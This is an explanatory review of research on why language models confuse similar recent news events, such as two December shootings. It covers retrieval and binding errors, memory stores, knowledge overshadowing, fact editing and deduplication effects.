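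### Why the two studies blame different stages

Suzgun and colleagues conclude that chatbots mostly fail because they don't find the right source, and that they nearly always answer correctly when they do. Hu and colleagues conclude that the strongest models mostly fail even after finding the right source. Both conclusions can be right because the studies differ in several ways.

The BBC questions were about details that may have appeared in only a few articles, sometimes in a language that search engines cover poorly. Such details are hard to find but easy to extract once a chatbot has the right article. TREK's questions were about facts that many pages report in conflicting versions, so a chatbot that finds a relevant page must still work out which version is correct. Of the 144 TREK questions, 64 came from a collection whose writers kept revising each question until leading models failed.

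The number of errors also varied by model. GPT-4o mini got about 650 BBC questions wrong, over 40% of all the errors that Suzgun and colleagues classified. Hu and colleagues traced errors in detail only for the two best systems in their test, which had good search tools. Search quality clearly matters in TREK too. When Hu and colleagues replaced OpenAI's own search with Tavily, an outside service, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70.1% to 41.0%, below the 48.6% it achieved without search.

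Some of the disagreement arises because the studies label errors differently. One BBC question asked for the budget per episode of the Canadian television show *Heated Rivalry*. The article said less than C$5 million, which it converted to US$3.6 million. Claude 4.5 Sonnet found two pages with the C$5 million figure and one with $3.6 million, then answered C$3.6 million. Suzgun and colleagues include this in their examples of retrieval and grounding failures. Under Hu and colleagues' method, the answer would pass the retrieval test because Claude had found the right number, and the error would probably count as distraction.

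The same would happen with similar events. Suppose someone asks how many people the gunman at Brown killed, and the chatbot answers 15, the number killed at Bondi. This table shows how each study would probably label the error.

| What went wrong | Suzgun and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| The search found only reports about Bondi | Retrieval failure or source divergence | Pre-retrieval or retrieval failure |
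| The search found reports on both attacks, and the chatbot used the wrong one | Source divergence or entity misbinding | Distraction |
| The chatbot took the wrong number from one article about both attacks | Reading comprehension or entity misbinding | Interpretation |

These cases need different remedies. A better search engine would help with the first row but not the third, where the chatbot already had the right article.

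### What rate of merge errors do the results support?

The results of Suzgun and colleagues' test give only a rough upper limit on how often chatbots confuse events, not a specific rate. If every case of source divergence, entity misbinding and temporal misalignment were a confusion of two events, there would be 584 such answers, or 4.6% of the total. Adding every retrieval failure would raise this to 1,165 answers, or 9.2%. The true share must be lower, because these categories include errors that were not confusions of two events, such as the case of the Indian sailors. The limit applies only to multiple-choice questions. Without options, 29 to 30% of answers were wrong, and the researchers did not sort those errors by cause.

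Even a full count of confused answers would not be a count of merge errors, because some of them would be detail transfers.

A broader audit of news answers doesn't show how often chatbots confuse events either, because it covered many kinds of problems. Suzgun and colleagues credit the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union with finding that 51% of AI-generated answers about BBC content had significant issues. The article they cite dates from May 2025, some months before the two organisations published their joint study, so the figure probably comes from earlier BBC research.

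An average over all news questions could also hide a serious problem, because most events have no lookalike in the same week. Suppose 630 of the 12,600 answers (5%) were about events with a recent lookalike, and chatbots confused the two events in 63 of them. The overall confusion rate would be only 0.5%, but the rate where confusion was possible would be 10%. Neither study recorded which of its questions were about events with a lookalike. The best models of late 2026 are also newer than the ones tested and may confuse events less often.

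## Can a language model keep two similar events apart in the text it is given?

Language models often keep similar events apart when a question fits only one event in the text. They do worse when the question fits several, or when different people or events share a name. After a web search, a model's context (the text it works from when it answers) might contain reports on both the shooting at Brown and the attack at Bondi, and the model has to attach each detail to the right event. Researchers who study this step usually supply the text themselves, so that a poor search can't cause a wrong answer.

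### Sorting two shuffled articles

An early test used sorting instead of questions. In *Picking Apart Story Salads*, Wang, Holgate and colleagues (2018) shuffled together at least eight sentences from each of two articles, a mixture they called a story salad, and had a program sort them back into two groups. A neural network estimated how likely each pair of sentences was to come from the same article, and a clustering method then formed the groups.

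The best version put 84.9% of sentences in the right group when the articles were *New York Times* stories from the same month. On the 1,000 mixtures with the most similar articles, its accuracy was 68.0%, compared with 52.5% for putting every sentence in one group. Accuracy on Wikipedia articles fell from 81.8% to 66.6% when both articles came from the same category about a war or conflict.

The researchers looked at 20 of the similar newspaper mixtures and judged that a person could not separate 10 of them. One combined two stories about Al Gore, George W. Bush and energy policy, and a sentence in which Bush attacks Gore's plan to release oil could have come from either. Only 3 of 20 similar Wikipedia mixtures were impossible to separate, and in many of the others a reader could use outside knowledge or inference. For example, one article gives John Randle's year of birth as 1855, so he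 was probably not the man who enrolled in a high school in 1913.

Whether two sentences belong together also depends on what else is in the mixture. A sentence about fighting in Chechnya and one about fighting in Afghanistan should be separated if the articles cover those two wars, but they would look like a pair if mixed with an article about baseball. Adding a component that processed the whole mixture raised the basic network's accuracy on the similar newspaper articles from 55.3% to 63.8%.

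### A book of invented events

A language model normally gets whole articles with headlines and dates, which makes the task easier, so newer tests ask about details. *Episodic Memories Generation and Evaluation Benchmark for Large Language Models* (Huet, Ben Houidi and Rossi, 2025) uses a book written by a model, in which each chapter describes one invented event. Each event has a date, a place, a main character and a kind of content, such as a scientific conference. The program that chose these values picked some much more often than others, so the same person or place appears in many chapters. The long version has 196 events in about 103,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but only 37 dates, 35 places, 34 people and 34 kinds of content.

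Each question gives some of these values and asks for another, such as every date on which a certain person attended a conference at a certain place. The answer may involve no events, one, or more than six. The table shows average F1 scores on the long book. Some models received the whole book, and others only the paragraphs that a search program retrieved for the question.

| Model | No matching event | 1 | 2 | 3 to 5 | 6 or more |
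|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, whole book | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 405B, whole book | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4o, retrieved paragraphs | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, retrieved paragraphs | 0.91 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

GPT-4o's score drops sharply when two events match instead of one, but this doesn't prove that it mixed events up. If a person attended conferences in two places and the model names only one, its precision is 1 and its recall is 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A model that always left out one of the two events would score higher than GPT-4o did.

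*Beyond Fact Retrieval* (Rajesh, Holur and colleagues, 2025) reported precision and recall separately for GPT-4o given the whole book. The results cover all 686 questions, including some event-order questions that the table above leaves out.

| Matching events | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| 3 to 5 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 6 or more | 0.81 | 0.23 |

Recall fell sharply while precision stayed about the same, so the model was mostly leaving events out. Confusion between events could still explain some of the wrong items. When only one event matched, average precision was 0.73, but the scores don't show how many of the wrong items came from other chapters and how many the model made up.

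Rajesh and colleagues also built a system, the Generative Semantic Workspace, that keeps a structured record as it goes through the book. For each passage, GPT-4o lists the people, their roles, what happened to them, and the time and place. Another step combines these lists into one record. To answer a question, the system looks up the names mentioned in the question and gives the model short summaries instead of chapters.

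In one chapter, an unnamed man attends a conference at the Metropolitan Museum of Art on 22 September 2026 and hears Carter Stewart speak. The chapter gives the date and place as part of the man's story, but the system has to link them to Stewart too. In another chapter, Stewart presents research at a golf course in March 2024. When asked where and when Stewart had presented, a rival system retrieved both chapters along with many others, and the model added three wrong locations to its answer.

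The workspace had an overall F1 of 0.850, compared with 0.771 for ordinary retrieval and 0.629 for the whole book. On a version with 2,000 chapters, the workspace scored 0.773 and ordinary retrieval scored 0.675. Precision on that version was almost identical (0.830 and 0.827), so nearly all of the gain came from finding more of the matching events. The workspace was hardly better at keeping wrong details out.

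The benchmark has 196 events on 37 dates, an average of more than five per date. Two conferences could take place on the same day in different cities, like the attacks at Brown and Bondi. But Huet and colleagues did not allow two chapters to share both a date and a place, or both a date and a person, so the book has no equivalent of two shootings in one city on the same day. Each chapter also gives its date in full, never as "yesterday".

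Some systems still had trouble finding events by date. When two events matched the question, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with retrieved paragraphs scored about 0.7 if the question gave the content and about 0.2 if it gave the date. This is probably because the date often appeared in only one paragraph of a chapter, so the search could find that paragraph and miss the one naming the person. GPT-4o with the whole book scored about 0.7 either way. All of these models date from 2024, and those of late 2026 may do much better.

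### When two people share a name

News reports often call two different events by the same name, such as "the shooting". The closest large test of this problem, *AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024), uses people, places and things that share a name. Language models wrote its 36,098 questions from passages in Wikipedia articles about these namesakes, and each question has a different answer for each namesake. A good response gives every answer the passages support and identifies which namesake each answer belongs to.

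One test question was when Senator Grundy served in the United States Senate. Felix Grundy served from 1829 to 1838, and Joseph R. Grundy from 1929 to 1930. The five models tested gave four kinds of answer.

| Type of answer | What the model wrote | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | Both men, each with the right dates | GPT-4 |
| Partial | Felix Grundy, with the right dates | Mistral-7B |
| Ambiguous | "Senator Grundy", with Felix's dates | Llama2-13b, GPT-3.5 |
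| Merged | "Senator Grundy" served from 1929 to 1930 "and again" from 1829 to 1838 | Llama2-7b |

A fifth category covers responses with no answer. Lee and colleagues consider merged answers the most harmful, because they present facts about several people as facts about one. The mistake is obvious here because the merged senator served two terms a century apart, but a reader might not notice if an answer merged two shootings from the same weekend.

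GPT-4 gave complete answers to about 38% of the questions, and to 58% when the prompt included two examples of complete answers. The examples helped GPT-4 far more than the other models, mainly because GPT-4 then named the people more often. Much of its original difficulty was therefore in failing to say whom it meant, which an instruction can partly fix. When given just one relevant passage, all five models usually gave the right answer with the right name.

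The scoring program can miss detail transfers. It checks whether each name and each answer appears somewhere in the response, so a response that gave each Grundy the other's dates would count as complete. Lee and colleagues read 600 responses and found no such swaps. The models were more likely to leave out the names than to attach details to the wrong name.

Checking facts one at a time can also miss a merge. FActScore, a common measure, splits a text into separate claims and calculates the share that are true. Chiang and Lee (2024), in *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, showed that a paragraph can pass this check while combining true facts about different people with the same name. The same could happen with events. For example, an invented summary might read, "The shooting began during an exam review. Police killed one of the gunmen. Fifteen people died." Each sentence is true of either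 the Brown or the Bondi shooting, but together they describe an attack that never happened. When Chiang and Lee used a version of the measure that accounts for shared names, the scores of four widely used open models fell by more than 10%.

### Noticing that two reports disagree

A model might avoid a merge if it noticed that one report gives two deaths and the other fifteen. Hossain and Karmaker (2026), in *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, tested 14 open models on pairs of news articles or peer reviews about the same event or topic. The models had to extract statements that agreed, statements that conflicted, and statements found in only one text. To see where they went wrong, the researchers also gave them easier versions of the task. These are the F1 scores of Gemma-4-31B, the best model overall:

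| What the model received | Agreeing statements | Conflicting statements |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of statements to judge | 89.8 | 87.3 |
| The relevant statements from both texts, unpaired | 67.8 | 74.9 |
| The two full texts | 61.1 | 48.6 |

The model was good at recognising a contradiction when given both statements, but much worse at finding the two statements in full texts. Similarity search is a limited remedy, because the sentence most similar to a statement in the other text was the conflicting one only 37% of the time. Hossain and Karmaker examined 300 errors and found that in 13.3% of them, both texts contained the relevant information but the model matched it incorrectly.

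These texts describe one event or topic, so the test doesn't measure whether models can tell two events apart. It does suggest that a model will seem better at this when asked "Do these two sentences describe the same shooting?" than when given two long reports and left to detect the difference unprompted.

### Interference from earlier entries

Earlier details in the context can also make later ones harder for a model to recall. Psychologists call this proactive interference, as when someone keeps typing an old password after changing it. Chupei Wang and Jiaqiu Vince Sun tested it in *Unable to Forget* (2025) by giving models a long series of updates to the same items and then asking only for the latest values. These came just before the question, so they should have been easy to find, but accuracy fell towards zero as the number of updates grew, dropping by roughly the same amount with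 each doubling. The wrong answers were typically earlier values of the same item, and telling the models to ignore earlier values helped little.

This resembles a live news page where the number of injured keeps changing. When a text covers two events, neither death toll replaces the other, but interference could still make the model confuse them if it treats "number killed" as one item instead of two. Wang and Sun did not test whether this happens.

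### How models attach details to names

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a model, and some of them have looked at how it connects a name with a detail. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (2023), Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt used short texts, such as one saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. A model represents each word as a vector, which changes from layer to layer. Feng and Steinhardt found that these vectors behave approximately like sums:

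Alice = meaning of "Alice" + b₁, France = meaning of "France" + c₁

Bob = meaning of "Bob" + b₂, Thailand = meaning of "Thailand" + c₂

The added parts are binding vectors. They work like matching tags, with b₁ and c₁ marking the first pair and b₂ and c₂ the second. To answer a question about Alice, the model looks for the country whose tag goes with hers. The researchers tested this by changing the vectors and leaving the text alone:

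1. They averaged the difference between the second name's vector and the first name's over many texts. The meanings of the names largely cancel out, leaving an estimate of b₂ − b₁.
2. They added this difference to Alice's vector and subtracted it from Bob's, which swaps the tags.
3. They asked where Alice lives. The model now tended to give Bob's city, Bangkok.

Random vectors of the same size did not have this effect, and swapping the tags of both the names and the countries restored the right answers. This is strong evidence that the tags cause the model's answers, because the text never changed. Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large model they tested from the Pythia and LLaMA families, and found that models had more trouble telling apart tags that were close together.

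With longer lists, the order of the pairs is not enough. In *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025), Yoav Gur-Arieh, Mor Geva and Atticus Geiger tested nine models on ten tasks with statements such as "Ann loves pie". When asked who loves pie, a model can find Ann in three ways:

- The positional mechanism uses her place in the list, for example as the name in the third statement.
- The lexical mechanism uses the word she is paired with, "pie".
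- The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to "Ann" herself.

To tell these mechanisms apart, the researchers ran a model on an altered list and copied part of its internal state into a run on the original list. They designed the lists so that each mechanism would produce a different name. The positional mechanism worked well near the beginning and end of a list but was unreliable in the middle, where the models used the other two more. A simple simulation that combined all three matched the models' predicted answers with 95% agreement.

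If models process news reports in a similar way, the lexical mechanism should help when a question contains a distinctive detail. For example, "How many people died at the Hanukkah celebration?" identifies the Bondi attack, but "How many people died in the shooting?" fits both attacks, so the model would have to rely on other clues, such as position. Position may be a poor clue when a search returns ten articles about two events in no particular order and the events are mentioned repeatedly in the middle of the text.

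Neither study tested whether a model can keep two similar events apart. Their statements mostly pair one distinct name with one distinct detail, whereas an event has a time, a place, several participants and a toll, spread over many sentences. It isn't known whether a model gives all the details of one event a common tag, or whether two similar events get tags that are close together. If they do, Feng and Steinhardt's result on nearby tags suggests that the model would be more likely to confuse the events.

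### Memory stores that add, update or merge

An AI agent, a program that uses a language model to work through long tasks or conversations, can't keep everything in its context, so many agents write notes to a separate store and retrieve them later. For each new event, the agent has to decide whether to create a new entry or add the event to an existing one, much like linking a report to a catalogue of events.

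In *MemBuilder* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a small language model makes this decision after each conversation. For events, it can choose among three actions:

- ADD creates a new entry with a date, a summary and details.
- UPDATE records a development of an earlier event and refers back to the old entry.
- MERGE combines several related events into one entry covering a range of dates, with a conclusion drawn from them.

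Suppose the store contains "2025-12-13: shooting at a university, 2 killed", and the user then mentions Sunday's attack in Sydney. The model should choose ADD, because the attack is a separate event. If it chose UPDATE, it might write that the death toll of the university shooting had risen to 15. If it chose MERGE, it might write "13–14 December: shooting, 17 killed". Later notes could then add to the mistake, as in an event catalogue.

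The instructions tell the model to keep old versions after an UPDATE or MERGE so that it can undo such a mistake, but it doesn't always keep them. Shen and colleagues first trained the model to imitate a stronger one. In one of their examples, this version replaced a user's French press coffee recipe with a new pour-over recipe without keeping the old one. After further training that rewarded the model when its notes led to correct answers, it kept both recipes.

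That reward may miss wrong merges because it depends on five questions about each conversation. A merge that corrupts a date doesn't lower the reward unless one of the questions requires that date. The researchers report overall accuracy (84.2% on LoCoMo, a test of memory for long conversations), but not how often the model merged two similar events.

The instructions for answering questions could both cause and prevent confusion between similar events. The model must prefer the most recent memory when memories contradict each other, which is right for a changed preference but wrong for two events with different tolls. It must also answer "Not answerable" if the memories describe only a similar event and not the one in the question. In the example given with the instructions, the question is about Caroline's charity race, but the memories include only Melanie's.

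The system answered 90.6% of LoCoMo's adversarial questions correctly, but ordinary retrieval with the same answering model scored 85.1%. Most of the system's success therefore probably came from the answering model and its instructions, not from how the notes were organised.

*REMem* (Shu, Jonnalagedda and colleagues, 2026) stores a dated summary of each event and keeps it even when a later summary contradicts it. If the embeddings of two summaries have a similarity above 0.8, the system links them but keeps both. It would probably link summaries of two similar shootings, and a search could still retrieve them separately by date. But the store keeps growing, and the model has to resolve any contradictions each time it answers.

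Keeping the original text makes mistakes easier to correct. A model that consults it for every question may confuse two events once and get them right the next time. If the model confuses them while writing notes and then discards the original text, every answer based on those notes will repeat the mistake.

REMem still confuses events when it reads its notes. In 46 of the 100 wrong LoCoMo answers that Shu and colleagues examined, it had found the right kind of information, or something similar, but picked the wrong value or misinterpreted what the information referred to. In a separate example, Andrew had adopted two dogs, Toby and Buddy, three months apart. REMem mixed up the events and gave the interval as one month, while ordinary retrieval got it right. Because REMem had kept its notes on both adoptions, a better model could still work out the correct interval.

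## Can a model learn two similar recent events without merging them?

A language model that answers without searching the web or reading notes relies on its weights, the numbers fixed in training that store what it learned. It should be able to learn two similar events separately if its training text describes both often enough and in enough different ways. Recent events are harder to learn separately because, when a developer stops collecting text, there are still few reports on them, many of those reports repeat early errors, and one event may have had far more coverage than another.

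If a developer had stopped collecting web pages on 17 December 2025, for example, the model would probably have learned the Brookline killing as a crime unrelated to the shooting at Brown. Its training data would have included the early injury counts for both attacks, but not the external review of the Brown shooting or the university's own account, which came out in 2026.

### What models know about the months before their cutoff

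Developers usually announce a single cutoff date for a model's training data, but the model may know an older version of a source better than the latest one. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) defines the effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model fits most closely. Cheng, Marone and colleagues collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited Wikipedia articles from 2016 to 2023 and measured each model's perplexity on them. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts a text better, so the month with the lowest perplexity is the effective cutoff.

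The training data for the RedPajama model included a copy of Wikipedia from March 2023, but the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia was in mid-2019. More than 80% of the Wikipedia text in its data came from versions older than 2023, because web crawls pick up many old copies. For *New York Times* articles, which rarely change after publication, the effective cutoffs of the models tested matched the end of their data. The mismatch therefore mainly affects pages that editors keep revising. For example, early versions of a Wikipedia article about an attack could give the wrong number of victims and outnumber the corrected version.

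*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) found that the perplexity method missed the end of the training data by 2.71 years on average across 13 models. Some of this gap is expected because Cheng and colleagues designed the method to find the version a model knows best, which may not be the latest.

Asking models about events is more direct. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, scores each answer from 0 to 2, and uses a program to find the dates at which a model's average score suddenly drops.

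| Model and period | Average score | Questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, before February 2023 | 1.25 | 28.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, February 2023 to December 2024 | 0.93 | 46.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, after December 2024 | 0.05 | 95.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, before September 2023 | 0.72 | 5.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, after September 2023 | 0.19 | 32.2% |

Claude Sonnet 4's answers became worse for events almost two years before its official cutoff of January 2025. GPT-OSS-120B's score dropped ten months before the official cutoff that Pęzik and colleagues give for it, July 2024. It still tried to answer about two thirds of the later questions. That is risky when a similar, better-known event exists, because the model might give that event's details instead. The questions were relatively easy in one way, because an average of ten outlets had covered each story. A shooting that only a local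 newspaper reported would probably be harder.

Other tests show a similar decline. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models' recall of notable world events was fairly stable for 2015 to 2022 and dropped for 2023 to 2025, although some of the later events came after the models' cutoffs. *KoAGE* (Kim, Jeon and Lee, 2026) found that five models could define only 13–30% of new Korean words from each model's cutoff year.

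A model can also recognise an event and get it wrong. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) asked models about 100 events from the prediction market Kalshi that had happened before the models' cutoffs. GPT-5 was right about every economic and political event it claimed to recall. Llama 4 Scout and Gemini 2.5 Flash claimed to recognise events in every category, but nearly all their answers about politics and the weather were false. The results don't show how many of these wrong answers described a different real event.

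### How the number and variety of reports affect recall

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, counted the training documents relevant to each of many quiz questions. For a question about the city where Dante was born, they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The largest BLOOM model answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when there were around 10,000. Accuracy rose by an average of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in relevant documents.

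To test whether the documents caused the difference, the researchers removed every document relevant to a sample of questions and trained another model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but changed little on those with few, which the original model had mostly got wrong anyway.

The counts are approximate. When the researchers checked 300 of the documents, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some. Counting would be even less reliable for similar events. An article about both December attacks mentions Brown University and Ahmed al Ahmed, so the program would count it as relevant to a question with the false answer that al Ahmed disarmed the gunman at Brown.

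*Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) avoids this problem by inserting invented facts into the training text a known number of times. In models with 360 million parameters, very small by current standards, accuracy rose quickly over the first 300 exposures and levelled off at around 1,000 exposures.

Repeating a text may not be enough for a model to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on biographies of 100,000 invented people. They then taught the models to answer questions about half of them and tested the models on the other half. Models that had seen only one biography of each person could memorise the text but mostly could not answer questions about it. *Physics of Language Models* (2023), part 3.2 of the same series, reports 9.7% accuracy with one biography per person and over 96.6% with five that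 differed in wording and sentence order.

This matters for news because many outlets reprint agency stories. A thousand copies of one Associated Press report expose a model to almost the same sentences a thousand times, but fifty articles by different reporters might do more to help it answer questions.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found a related effect when adding facts to already trained models. Models trained on repeated statements scored 26–28 points higher under lenient marking than under strict marking, because many of their answers were only approximately right. The gap was 3–4 points for models trained on varied examples. An approximate answer such as "a mass shooting in December 2025" would fit both the Brown and Bondi shootings.

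Heavy coverage of one event could also help a model learn about another. When Allen-Zhu and Li trained a model on many varied biographies of some people, it got better at answering questions about people with only one biography. But every person in their data had a unique full name, while news reports may call two different attacks "the shooting".

### When the better-known event supplies the answer

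Uneven coverage is harmful if a model answers a question about the lesser-known event with a detail from the better-known one. In *Knowledge Overshadowing Causes Amalgamated Hallucination in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024) call the general problem knowledge overshadowing. A question often sets several conditions, and a model may follow the one with the most common associations and ignore another. For example, when the researchers later asked the open model OLMo for outstanding female AI scientists, its answer included two men, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio.

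*The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how this error grows. The researchers trained models from scratch on artificial token sequences, which let them control exactly how often each pattern appeared. The patterns came in pairs that shared some tokens but had different answers. For questions about the December attacks, the shared part might be "How many people died in the shooting at", the distinguishing parts "Bondi" and "Brown", and the answers 15 and 2. If Bondi had more coverage, an overshadowing error would be to answer 15 for Brown.

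Their measure is the relative hallucination rate:

R = HR / RR

HR is how often the model gives the common answer to the rarer question, where it is wrong. RR is how often it gives that answer to the common question, where it is right. R is 0 if the model never makes the error and 1 if it gives the common answer equally often to both questions. The researchers found that R rises with the logarithm of three quantities:

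R = α log(P/P_c)

R = β log(L/L_c)

R = γ log(S/S_c)

P is the number of training examples of the common pattern divided by the number of examples of the rarer one. L is the length of the whole question divided by the length of its distinguishing part. S is the size of the model. The remaining letters are constants fitted to the results. Each formula describes the effect of changing one of P, L and S while the other two stay fixed.

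Because of the logarithm, multiplying P by the same factor always adds the same amount to R. If R were 0.2 when one event has twice as many reports as the other, and 0.4 when it has ten times as many, it would be 0.6 at fifty times as many. With R at 0.6, a model that gave Bondi's death toll correctly 90% of the time would give that toll for Brown 0.6 × 90% = 54% of the time. These values are invented to illustrate the formula, and nobody has measured them for the two attacks.

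The length formula suggests that a more specific question is safer. In "How many people died in the Brown shooting?", only one of the eight words, "Brown", rules out Bondi, so L is 8, counting words instead of tokens. In "How many people died at Brown University in Providence, Rhode Island?", five of the eleven words point to Brown, so L is 2.2. Zhang and colleagues give a similar example with GPT-4o and Schrödinger's cat. In a short question where the cat was already dead before it went into the box, GPT-4o put the chance that the cat was alive at 0%. In a longer version of the puzzle, where "dead" was a smaller part of the text, it answered 50%.

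The finding that larger models make more of these errors is surprising, since Kandpal and colleagues found that larger models recalled rare facts better. Both results could be true because few rare facts in a quiz are worded almost the same as a well-known one. A larger model may know more about a minor shooting and still be more likely to confuse it with a famous one.

Zhang and colleagues then tested the law by training existing models on invented facts, including the times and places of events. The law predicted the error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%, which would be about four percentage points if the true rate was 50%.

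This is good evidence that frequent answers displace rare ones, but weaker evidence about similar events. In one location example, five training statements had the answer "Dubai" and one had "Istanbul". The statements described unrelated things, such as a musician taking a job in Paris and a toy company moving its headquarters to London, and had no connection to their assigned answers. Real reports of two attacks, however, contain many consistent clues about which is which, and some articles compare the two explicitly. The law therefore suggests that confusion is more likely when one event appears much more often than the other, but it can't be used to predict how often a model would confuse Brown with Bondi.

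The researchers also tried to correct the error while a model is answering. Their program removes words from the question one at a time and checks whether the prediction changes. If removing "Brown" makes little difference, the model has probably ignored it, so the program lowers the probability of answers that the model would have given without that word. On questions about when events happened, this raised the accuracy of Llama-2-7b-chat from 41.4% to 65.0%. Asking the model to reason step by step instead lowered accuracy slightly, to 40.4%.

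### Adding an event to a trained model

Developers can also teach a model about an event after its main training, but the new information may affect its answers to questions about other things. In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) tested this with 1,320 short texts, most of them strange or false. Each ended in one of 12 keywords, which were colours, places, jobs or foods. After a model learned a text in which the colour of joy was vermilion, it became more likely to describe sand, polluted water and human skin as vermilion.

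They call this priming, and measure it by comparing the probability of the keyword after unrelated openings on the same theme:

priming score = average of (probability after training / probability before training)

A high score can still mean a low probability. If the chance of "vermilion" rises from 0.001% to 0.1%, the score is 100, but the model will rarely use the word. In some cases, though, the new word replaced an answer that the model had given with high confidence.

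Priming was common when the model had originally given the keyword a probability below about 1 in 1,000 in the new text, and rare above that level. Showing the model a text three times, 20 training steps apart, was enough to produce this pattern. A mass shooting at Bondi Beach was very unlikely, so a model that learned about it this way might become more likely to name Bondi when asked where some other shooting happened. Sun and colleagues did not test such a case, but their keywords included place names.

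They also inserted two texts at once and found that neither changed how much priming the other caused. But the texts in each pair had different themes, such as a colour and a job. Priming was much stronger within a theme than across themes, so the result may not hold for two reports of shootings, which would share a theme.

Two remedies reduced priming while the models still learned the new text. Rewriting the text to lead up to the surprising keyword more gradually cut the median priming score by 75% in PaLM-2 and 50% in Gemma and Llama. Discarding the largest 8% of weight updates cut the median score by 96% in PaLM-2. When the researchers put the text in the model's context instead of training on it, priming also depended much less on how surprising the keyword was.

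Researchers who edit single facts in a model check for similar damage by asking about neighbouring facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and co-authors made models accept false statements, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, then tested whether the models still preferred the true answer for related subjects, such as other landmarks in Paris. GPT-2 XL did so in 78.1% of cases before editing, 40.4% after ordinary further training on the false statement, and 75.4% after editing with their own method, ROME. The model had already learned these neighbouring facts in its main training, whereas two attacks in one weekend would both be new to it.

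An event also changes many facts at once. *Event-level Knowledge Editing* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test called ELKEN, with 1,515 events to add to a model, 6,449 questions about facts that follow from them and 10,150 questions about likely future trends. *Revisiting Parameter-Based Knowledge Editing in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most methods that change a model's weights did poorly even when adding a single event. They almost completely failed when adding events one after another, as a developer would need to do to add Brown and then Bondi. AlphaEdit, which works well on single facts, was much worse on events with several participants and attributes. Supplying the information in the model's context seemed more promising.

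Longer training doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers continued training models on documents with updated facts. The models learned facts about frequently mentioned entities but later forgot them, and they learned almost nothing about rare entities. In one run of 100 passes through the documents, recall peaked after three to five passes and then collapsed, although the model still predicted the text better than it had before this training.

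### Could a filter delete the second event?

Developers usually remove duplicate text before training. A filter that also removes near-duplicates could delete a report of a second event because it closely resembles a report of the first. This is an inference from how such filters work. Cheng and colleagues studied duplicates in training data but did not measure how often filters delete reports of separate events.

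Many filters compare short runs of words. Take two 300-word reports of different shootings in one city, both written from the same template. They differ in only four words: the street, the victim's age, the hour and the hospital. Each report contains 296 runs of five consecutive words. If the four words are far apart, each one changes five runs, so 20 runs differ and 276 match. A common measure of overlap divides the matching runs by all the distinct runs in the two reports:

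276 / (276 + 20 + 20) = 0.87

A filter with a threshold of 0.8 would delete one of the reports. If no other outlet had covered that shooting, the model would never learn about it. In 100-word reports with the same four differences, the overlap would be 76/116, or 0.66, and the filter would keep both. The risk is therefore greatest for long, formulaic reports with few distinguishing details, such as automatically written notices of small earthquakes. News articles about Brown and Bondi differ in far more than four words.

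Some filters work on passages instead of whole documents. The filter used for C4, a large collection of web text, kept only one copy of any three-sentence passage that appeared more than once. It would remove a repeated police appeal for witnesses from the second report but leave the rest of the article.

Removing duplicates can also make coverage more even. Suppose one attack has 1,000 articles, 900 of them reprints of three agency stories, and another has 50 articles, all different. The first has 20 times as many articles as the second, but keeping only one copy of each agency story leaves it with 103, about twice as many. If the law of overshadowing applies, more even coverage should reduce the risk of confusion.

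In practice, filters miss many copies. Cheng and colleagues found two C4 documents that differed only in their spacing, and exact duplicates in the RedPajama data. They also found that removing duplicates can change which version of a page a model knows best. The Pile, the collection used to train the Pythia models, deliberately included three copies of Wikipedia from March 2020. When its makers removed the extra copies, the effective cutoff moved earlier because older versions from the web had more influence. A filter that removed repeated copies of a corrected report could similarly leave several slightly different early versions.

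### Do models record when they learned something?

A model that kept track of when it learned each fact might have another way to separate two events. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) trained a small Llama model on six sets of questions and answers about famous people, one set after another. They replaced every name with an invented one so that the model could not use what it already knew. They then examined its activations, the values it computes as it processes text.

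The average activations for the six sets lay along a line in the order of training. A simple classifier could tell people in the first set from people in the last with over 90% accuracy, even when it hadn't been trained on those people. Differences in the model's confidence or the size of the activations didn't fully explain this. In a version with two sets, the researchers also trained the model to say which set a person came from, and it was right 79.8% of the time.

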